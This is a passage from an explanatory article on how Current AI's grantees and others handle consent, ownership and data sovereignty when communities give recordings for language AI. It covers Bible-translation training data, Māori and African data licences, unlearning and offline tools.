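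Bdeir replies that companies build multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context". Consent is separate from quality, because a model trained on recordings that speakers never agreed to share could still use their language perfectly. But if companies are trying to expand their market, they will also neglect languages with few speakers, since they have good reason to serve hundreds of millions of Hindi speakers and almost none to serve a few thousand people in the Amazon.

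Some offline products fit this prediction. The Indian company Sarvam offers speech recognition that runs on people's own devices in the ten most popular Indian languages. In November 2026, ZenteiQ released two small models for offline use under the government's IndiaAI Mission, which also cover ten Indian languages and English. Small models have limited capacity, and developers tend to use it for the languages that most customers speak. If Suno Sutra works well offline in all 22 of its languages, it will serve languages that these products do not.

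Its language coverage is less unusual among online models. Soket Labs released EKA-1 on the same day as ZenteiQ's models. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026) reports that EKA-1 covers English and all 22 scheduled languages listed in India's constitution, and that the developers' claims still need testing on real work.

The case for public or community money is strongest for languages outside such lists. Mozilla gives the example of te reo Māori, which offers companies almost no customers, but for which a New Zealand broadcaster is developing speech models. Bhashini is doing similar work on Sourashtra and on Bhili, a tribal language that Nag said has no script. Large models may pick up some of these languages as they train on more of the web, but they cannot learn much that way about a language people rarely write.

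Language tools also need maintenance. Languages gain new words, and a speech model that works today may not run on newer phones or chips. A company can drop a language that loses money, and a grant-funded project can stop when its grant ends. Bhashini has government backing, and the Māori broadcaster has a community that uses its work every day. Current AI's grants and prototypes have no comparable guarantee, so their long-term value depends largely on whether partners like these take them over.

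## Who controls the data communities provide

A speech model for a small language depends on people who agree to be recorded. The Next Web describes Current AI's approach as building with communities and keeping their data local. Current AI has also promised an open stack, whose parts anyone may copy and reuse. These promises conflict whenever a community wants to stop someone from using the data it provided.

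### One recording and four kinds of control

Suppose a linguist records a grandmother in an Amazonian village explaining how her family prepares a medicinal plant. She agrees to let the linguist use the recording for a dictionary. The linguist's university stores the file with an American cloud company, and ten years later a developer asks the university for a copy to train a speech model.

| Term | Meaning | In this example |
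|---|---|---|
| Consent | A person's agreement to a particular use | The grandmother agreed to a dictionary, but not to AI training |
| Ownership | Legal rights over the recording, such as copyright | Probably the university, under its contract with the linguist |
| Custody | Possession of the file and control over access to it | The cloud company, on the university's behalf |
| Data sovereignty | A community's power to decide who may collect, hold and use data about it or made by it | The village has none, because nobody has to ask it |

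Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. The university could ask the grandmother for permission to train a model, but her neighbours, who know the same remedy, would still have no say. It could move the file to a computer in the village but keep the copyright, which would let it go on licensing other copies. Or it could give the village council the copyright to a file that only the university could open. Copyright protects a particular recording or text but not the knowledge in it, so the remedy itself usually has no copyright owner.

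Indigenous peoples have a stricter standard of consent. The 2007 United Nations declaration on their rights refers to "free, prior and informed consent", which means a people has to agree without pressure, before a project starts and knowing what it involves. The grandmother could not have given informed consent to AI training if neither she nor the linguist knew at the time that anyone might use the recording that way.

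### Open release and the right to refuse

Bdeir's idea of openness leaves communities little room to refuse use of their data. In the interview that Graham edited, she described openness as the right to take something "and make it yours", then leave it for someone else to do the same. The older open-source definition that Mozilla uses is equally strict, since two of its ten points forbid discrimination against people or groups and against fields of endeavour. A village could not call its licence open source if it let a Brazilian university use its recordings but refused Google, or if it allowed health research but not advertising.

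According to Granted AI, a service for finding grants, Current AI's "Build" programme requires components to be open, accessible and auditable, while its "Fund" programme emphasises community ownership. A dataset that a community controls could therefore win a grant from Fund but not meet Build's requirements.

The definition of open-source AI is more flexible because it lets developers describe data they cannot share instead of releasing it. A model trained on the village's restricted recordings could still qualify as open source. But anyone, including a company the village had refused, could then download the weights and get much of the benefit of the recordings without having access to them.

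More than half a million volunteers have given recordings in hundreds of languages to Mozilla's Common Voice project. *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the rise of generative AI led some communities to ask who really benefits from open datasets. Some still preferred fully open licences, while others wanted more transparency, control or payment.

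Refusing to share data also has drawbacks, and they affect more than large companies. MIT Media Lab's *AI Training Can Undermine the Open Web* points out that websites which block crawlers also shut out public-interest researchers, archivists and independent developers. Large companies can often cope better because they can afford to buy data or record their own. A village that refuses all requests may therefore mostly exclude small local projects, such as a startup that would have made a dictionary app for the village.

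### Bible translations as training data

As an example of missing consent, Bdeir said that missionary translations of the Bible into some Indigenous languages become training data before the communities have agreed to anything.

This can happen without anybody intending harm. A missionary organisation asks a few local speakers to translate the New Testament and read it aloud. Its publisher owns the copyright and puts the text and audio online to reach as many people as possible. A developer then finds hours of clear speech with a matching transcript, which is very rare for a small language. Verse numbers are nearly the same in every translation, so a program can easily pair each passage with its English equivalent. The translators and readers agreed to a religious project, and the publisher may have allowed the download, but nobody asked the other speakers of the language whether they wanted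 a model of it.

Meta has used such recordings on a large scale. Prayer Alert's *AI-related Bible translation* reports that Meta trained a speech tool on Bible stories, sermons and songs in more than 6,255 languages and dialects. That figure better describes the recordings than the finished tool, because the Massively Multilingual Speech models Meta released in 2023 could transcribe speech and read text aloud in about 1,100 languages, largely thanks to readings of the New Testament.

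Prayer Alert, a Christian publication, welcomes the project because the Bible is "helping AI learn other languages". Wycliffe USA, a Bible translation organisation, has also used machine-assisted drafting for two decades. If translators miss errors in a machine's draft, those errors could enter the published text and then the training data of later models. In a language with few other books, these errors could make up a noticeable share of what a model learns.

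The example is stronger evidence of a lack of consent than of harm. Many speakers value these translations, and some would be glad to have a speech model, which may be the only one for their language. But speakers who objected could not refuse, because the publisher owned the text and audio. A community licence would not have helped them, since only the owner of a work can choose its licence.

### Principles and licences

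In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles, a widely used statement of what communities that provide data should be able to expect. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A project should leave the community better off, and the community should have authority over its data. Researchers should be able to show how their work supports the community and put people's rights and wellbeing first for as long as the data exists.

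The principles are not binding on their own. A funder or an archive can make them binding by writing them into its contracts, and Current AI could do so in its grant agreements. A company that has not signed such a contract can ignore them.

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building Māori speech models, has put similar ideas into a licence. According to Mozilla, the licence is meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. It is named after *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori word for guardianship, and Te Hiku acts as the recordings' guardian rather than their owner. Te Hiku considers requests for access according to Māori custom and expects Māori to benefit from any use. It can turn a company down, and it has a legal claim against anyone who accepts the terms and then breaks them.

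However, a licence does little to restrict a developer who finds other data. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recognition model, on audio from the web, including over a thousand hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku could refuse to supply its own collection, but it had no control over other Māori broadcasts and videos online.

Some African licences set different terms for different users. Researchers at the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which lets people in Africa and other developing countries use a dataset freely but requires users in richer countries to share the benefits. South African researchers wrote the Esethu licence for a collection of speech in isiXhosa. It gives African developers free access and charges outside companies fees that go towards more data.

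In principle, this licence lets local startups use the data for free while companies like Google have to pay, but "local" is hard to define. Google has an AI research centre in Ghana, for example, and could ask to use the data there. A Kenyan startup could also train a model under the free terms and publish the weights, giving a foreign company most of what it would otherwise have to pay for. The licence can forbid this, but somebody has to notice the breach, prove it and pay for a lawsuit abroad. Japanese copyright law also broadly permits AI training without the owner's permission, so a licence based on copyright alone may have little force in Japan.

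Mozilla's Data Collective, which launched in November 2025, offers several licences, so contributors can share data openly, require credit, limit use to education or research, restrict access to certain places or ask for payment. Its founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, calls the aim "fair value exchange". A platform like this can also record who has downloaded each dataset, which gives a community a starting point for tracing unauthorised use of its recordings.

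### What a community can do after training

All these tools work best before training. A developer who loses the right to a recording can delete the file, but training on it has already slightly changed a huge number of weights that every other example also changed. The surest way to remove the recording's influence is to train the model again without it. For a model like Apertus, that would cost millions of dollars, which nobody will spend over one ten-minute recording. Cheaper "unlearning" methods exist, but checking that they have removed all of the recording's influence is difficult.

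Regulators can order a company to delete a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete the models it had developed with its users' photos. Such an order works when one company has the only copy, but nobody can recall published weights. A community that later changes its mind about sharing its data therefore has less protection if the model is open and public than if it is closed and commercial.

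Developers can avoid part of this problem by keeping community data separate from the main model. They could train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the community's recordings and leave the original weights unchanged. If the community withdrew, the developers could delete the adapter and still have a working model. Alternatively, they could leave the material out of training and let the model search it when somebody asks a question, as Zurich's city chatbot does with official documents. The community could then remove a story from the collection within hours.

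| Tool | What it can enforce | Where it fails after training |
|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | Nothing alone, but a funder can put them in a contract | Developers who never signed have no duty to respond |
| Te Hiku's licence | Who gets Te Hiku's recordings, and on what terms | A breach is hard to prove, and the model can't easily forget |
| African licences with different terms | Payment or other benefits from richer users | Free users may pass on a model to companies that should have paid |
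| Local machines | Outsiders never receive the data | Published weights can still carry what the model learned |

### Offline tools in the Amazon

Portal sem Porteiras, a Brazilian association with experience of community-run internet networks, plans to use its grant from Current AI for offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the territory. The Next Web's report does not list the tools or identify who will use them.

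With an offline tool, the community downloads a model once and runs it on its own machine. The recordings don't go to a data centre, so no outsider has a copy to misuse. This is better protection than a licence, which depends on a company's good faith or on a court. But somebody has to supply electricity, repair the machine in a humid climate and keep a backup that also stays in the territory. The model also has to be small enough for local hardware, which limits how well it can answer, and the person with the password gains considerable power over everyone else's stories.

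Atmos' *Indigenous Groups Are Safeguarding Culture With Their Own ChatGPT* describes another Amazonian project, Tainá, a chatbot originally meant to preserve knowledge of the Mura, Sateré-Mawé and Tikuna cultures. People send it voice recordings, images and videos through the messaging app Telegram, and these become training data. Anyone with an ordinary phone can take part, which makes collecting material much easier. But messages to a Telegram chatbot pass through Telegram's servers, so a recording leaves the territory as soon as somebody sends it.

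Tainá also shows how a project's scope can change. Users can ask it questions in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Bahasa and Swahili, none of which is the traditional language of the three peoples. One user was surprised that it had information about a park in Rio de Janeiro. It probably has this information because people can now add material from elsewhere. That may be an improvement, but people who contributed to an archive of their own culture may not have agreed to contribute to a general archive.

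### Arab cultural history as a database

The Lebanese grantee, the Institute for Worldmaking, plans to turn Arab cultural history into databases that computers can read. It already runs one, FAHRAS, named after an Arabic word for "index". According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Institute for Worldmaking (IWM)*, FAHRAS traces how major institutions around the world acquire, describe or exclude futurist works by Arab artists. The institute also wants to bring ancestral knowledge, speculative fiction and cultural archives into AI systems.

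It probably grew out of an artwork. MIT ACT's *The Institute for Worldmaking* describes a reading room of the same name in Beirut's Sursock Museum. Raafat Majzoub built the room, mostly from upcycled foam, as a scale model of a fictional institute from the novel *The Perfumed Garden*. It held texts and published new ones.

The project fits the culture programme that grew out of Bdeir's iftar flyer, because a database could correct some of the Western imagery in training data. Where a museum might describe a painting only as "Oriental scene", a database entry could give the artist's name, the date and the artist's own account of the work in separate fields. Developers could use the entry as a caption when they train an image generator, or let a chatbot look it up.

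Artists usually want people to see their work, so secrecy matters less here than in the Amazon, but ownership is more complicated. An artist's heirs may own the copyright to a painting while a museum owns the canvas and a photographer has rights to the photograph of it. The institute can license the descriptions it writes, but it may need permission from several people to include an image. If it publishes only text, it avoids needing most of these permissions but does less to change what image generators produce.

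### Tools for checking AI systems

The African Internet Rights Alliance, a coalition of digital rights groups, received its grant for tools to audit AI systems. An audit tests whether a system works as its operator promised and whether it treats people fairly. An auditor could, for example, send a lender's AI pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare the approval rates.

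Audits could also help communities enforce their licences. A community could plant a few invented phrases in a dataset before sharing it, then test whether a new model completes them unusually well. If it does, that is strong evidence that the developer used the data. A model that doesn't may still have been trained on the data, because models can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. The training method that stops Apertus from memorising copyrighted books would also make this kind of misuse harder to detect, but the Apertus team has published its data sources, so a community can check those first.

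It is too early to judge any of these projects. The grants were less than six months old at the start of December 2026, and coverage of the awards describes plans rather than results. The size of each grant is also unknown because, according to Granted AI, Current AI's website does not list it.

Bdeir admits that no grantee has fully resolved who owns the data. In her view, the point is that they make the question part of their work. That position is reasonable while a project is being designed, but weaker once the project releases something. A community can open restricted data later, but it cannot take back recordings it has already published.

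Before the first release, the grantees need to decide who can refuse uses of the data, though they don't need to settle every question of ownership. Current AI could make this decision a condition of payment. The decision is most urgent for Masakhane's African language datasets, which are meant for other people to train models on, whereas the data in the Amazon can stay there.

### Who speaks for a community

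Data sovereignty assumes that a community can reach a decision, but its members may want different things. A grandmother may want to record a remedy before she dies, while her brother thinks only their family should know it. Her grandchildren may care more about having a phone that works in their language.

The Mozilla Data Collective leaves decisions to the people who create the data, while the CARE principles emphasise the authority of the community as a whole. If each speaker decides alone, one villager can give away knowledge everyone else wanted to protect, but a council with that power can stop a woman from publishing her own life story. Voting does not solve this, because a majority can overrule the few families who hold the knowledge. A veto for every member would let one person block a speech model everyone else wanted.

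It makes more sense for the type of material to determine who must agree to share it. Speakers could decide for themselves about ordinary conversation, while sharing a family's remedies or a group's rituals would need the agreement of that family or group. Projects could also give people a set period to withdraw their data before the first training run, since withdrawing it afterwards achieves much less.

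Collective control is harder to justify for widely spoken languages. Tens of millions of people in several countries speak Swahili, and no organisation can claim to represent them all, so individual consent and fair pay for speakers are more realistic. A village with its own language and a recognised council is much closer to the kind of community the CARE principles describe.

Funders also influence who gets to speak by choosing whom to pay. According to Granted AI, Current AI has no regular open call for grants and has found most of its partners through direct contact. This is a practical way for a new funder to start, but it favours organisations that Current AI already knows. Portal sem Porteiras can build a good offline tool for an Indigenous territory without authority to consent for the people who live there. Its grant agreement could name the body that has that authority and set out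 how community members can challenge that body's decisions.
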